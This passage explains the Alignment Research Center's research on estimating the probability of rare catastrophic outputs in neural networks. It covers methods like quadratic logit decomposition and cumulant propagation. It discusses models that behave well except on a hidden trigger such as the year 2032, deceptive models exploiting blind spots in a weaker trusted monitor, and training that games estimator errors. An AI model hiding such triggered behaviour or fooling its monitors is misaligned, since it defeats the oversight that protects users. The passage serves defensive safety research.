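*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a case in which testers might never find a failure or even a near-failure. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers can change the dates on news articles, but the model may detect that other details do not fit. Testers could instead fill in the president's name and many other details at random, which would leave a tiny probability that everything fits. Sampling would almost never produce that combination, but analyzing the network's structure might show how the model would respond to it.

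Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that studies the theory of AI alignment. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, explains how structure could replace examples. Suppose a program that detects catastrophes raises an alarm only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of an alarm is then

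10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Researchers can estimate each factor separately with roughly three million samples in all, whereas observing even one alarm would take about 10¹⁸ samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a more extreme version with twenty independent features, each active 1% of the time, so the probability that all twenty are active at once is 10⁻⁴⁰.

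As with the two controllers that check each other, the estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If a single cause produces all three, the probability of an alarm could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

### First experiments on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) turns this idea into a measurable task called *low probability estimation*. Given a model, an exactly specified distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate how often the property holds when it is too rare to observe by sampling.

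Experiments first published in 2024 used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two or four layers. The rare event was that the model ranked a particular token as the most likely next one. For each model and each of eight input distributions, the experiments used 256 tokens whose probability of being ranked first was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured with about four billion samples. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

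Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. The other two extrapolated from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. The better of these two, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the final activations for each input into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real examples into about four billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token.

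Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than ordinary sampling. The fourth method, which fitted a normal distribution, was barely better than guessing the same number every time. This was a setback for the centre's approach, since the methods that searched for examples performed best.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless point to cases where no feasible search would succeed. If a network computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the result as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶.

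Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisit the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities before scoring them, which nobody could do in a real application. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimates exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no suitable input. Quadratic logit decomposition avoids this but tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts are not always independent.

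Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many sets of activations and scores how close each comes to producing the token. It discards the sets that score below a threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If each of eight rounds keeps a tenth of the sets, the estimate is 10⁻⁸, even though the event in each round has a probability of one in ten.

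When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. This method can also be biased because it draws activations from a fitted distribution that may not match the real one in the tail.

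### The matching sampling principle

After these experiments, the centre turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, an estimate based on that structure can always be at least as accurate as random sampling in about the same computing time. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of parameters and does not have to make sense to a person.

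The estimate must also be *mechanistic*, which means roughly that it is made without assuming untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a function has a million possible inputs, a structural analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the function gives 1 on all of the 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001, unless the explanation gave a reason to expect 1 on the other inputs too. This rule guards against a model that behaves well only on the inputs people test.

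An explanation could satisfy a simple version of the principle just by stating the answer. The centre therefore requires one explanation to work, on average, for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, so researchers can prove the principle only in particular cases.

The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The paper studies MLPs with random weights, as networks have before training. The task was to estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it.

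Their method, *cumulant propagation*, describes each layer's activations by summary statistics called cumulants. The first two are the means and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. The estimate is the mean of the last layer.

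For a network of width w and fixed depth, reaching a squared error of order ε² by sampling takes time proportional to w²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to only w/ε² if ε is small enough and the fixed functions are polynomials. In experiments with networks of width 256, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The current code often takes longer to run than sampling, even when it performs fewer operations.

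The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues made the final layer of a four-layer network output 1 if a value exceeded a high threshold and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶. By the earlier formula, sampling would have a relative error of about 1,000% with 5,695 samples and would need over six million samples to reach 30%.

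### Objections and the centre's replies

One objection is that the general problem of accurately estimating an arbitrary efficient program's average output is at least as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP, which computer scientists widely believe have no efficient general solution. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* accepts this but argues that a less accurate estimate may be enough.

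Its example is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which is true for 7/8 of all possible inputs. If the clauses were independent, a formula with 100 of them would be true with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is a reasonable estimate for a randomly chosen formula, even though the exact probability is hard to compute. The estimate could be badly wrong if someone selected the formula because it is often true, but knowing how they selected it would help correct the error. Training selects a network's weights, so the centre hopes to build the explanation alongside the network, updating it at each training step. It expects this to take about as much computation as the training itself.

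*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives another reason to observe training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them after training would be hopeless. But according to the overview, the centre does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

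Errors can also be correlated across layers. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both the result and x. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 100%. A method that summarises one layer at a time may lose the connection between x and h(x), treat the two results as independent coin flips and estimate 50%. The centre calls layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed for this reason and hopes to detect such repetition by analysing all the layers together. Cumulant propagation also works layer by layer. Networks with independent random weights are very unlikely to repeat a computation in this way, but trained networks might.

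The estimate also depends on a program that can recognise a catastrophe. By default, the centre plans to use a weaker but trusted AI system, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger one. This detector could miss most catastrophes and still be useful, because even a small chance of catching a deceptive model would make that model's estimated risk higher than a harmless one's. The plan fails if the detector has no chance of recognising some kind of catastrophe and the stronger system can exploit this. It also fails if harmless models set off false alarms more often than deceptive models make mistakes. As a remedy, the centre proposes determining whether an action looks safe because it is safe or because the model chose it to look that way. According to the 2026 overview, nobody has yet stated this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

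The estimate applies only to the specified input distribution. The centre suggests widening this distribution with random variations or treating a team's whole process for inventing test cases as the distribution. The method could then account for test cases that the team would invent only once in a trillion attempts. But if the model would fail on an input that the process could never produce, the estimated risk will still be too low. The distribution of real user queries also has no exact mathematical description. The overview proposes learning it from samples and analysing only the network mechanistically, but says the centre has done little concrete work on this.

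### Training against the estimate

An estimated failure probability could also be part of the training objective. If the estimate is a smooth function of the parameters θ, engineers can compute its gradient and adjust θ to lower the estimate. If a structural method could estimate the failure probability in the running example to within 30%, every update would include a loss between 7 and 13 per episode, compared with the true value of 10, even though no disaster had occurred in training.

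Wu and Hilton point out that with importance sampling this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from examples of the failure. Training against a structural estimate could reduce the probability of failures that no search has found. But the estimate would have to stay accurate as the policy changed. Otherwise, as with a learned reward model, training could lower the estimate by exploiting its errors instead of making the policy safer.

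So far, researchers have shown only that training on such estimates can work in small networks. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by following the gradient of a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the network moved away from its random starting point. They also cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used a related method to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. The imitation experiment included no rare event with a large loss, so it did not test the main safety benefit expected of the method.

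The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to keep the estimate accurate after each training update, which the centre expects to be much harder. Cumulant propagation tracks only the simplest departures from a normal distribution, but training can make particular complicated ones important. In his 2025 talk, Hilton said the centre had not shown that its approach could match sampling in realistic transformers. In 2026 the centre still said it was a long way from training the most advanced models this way.
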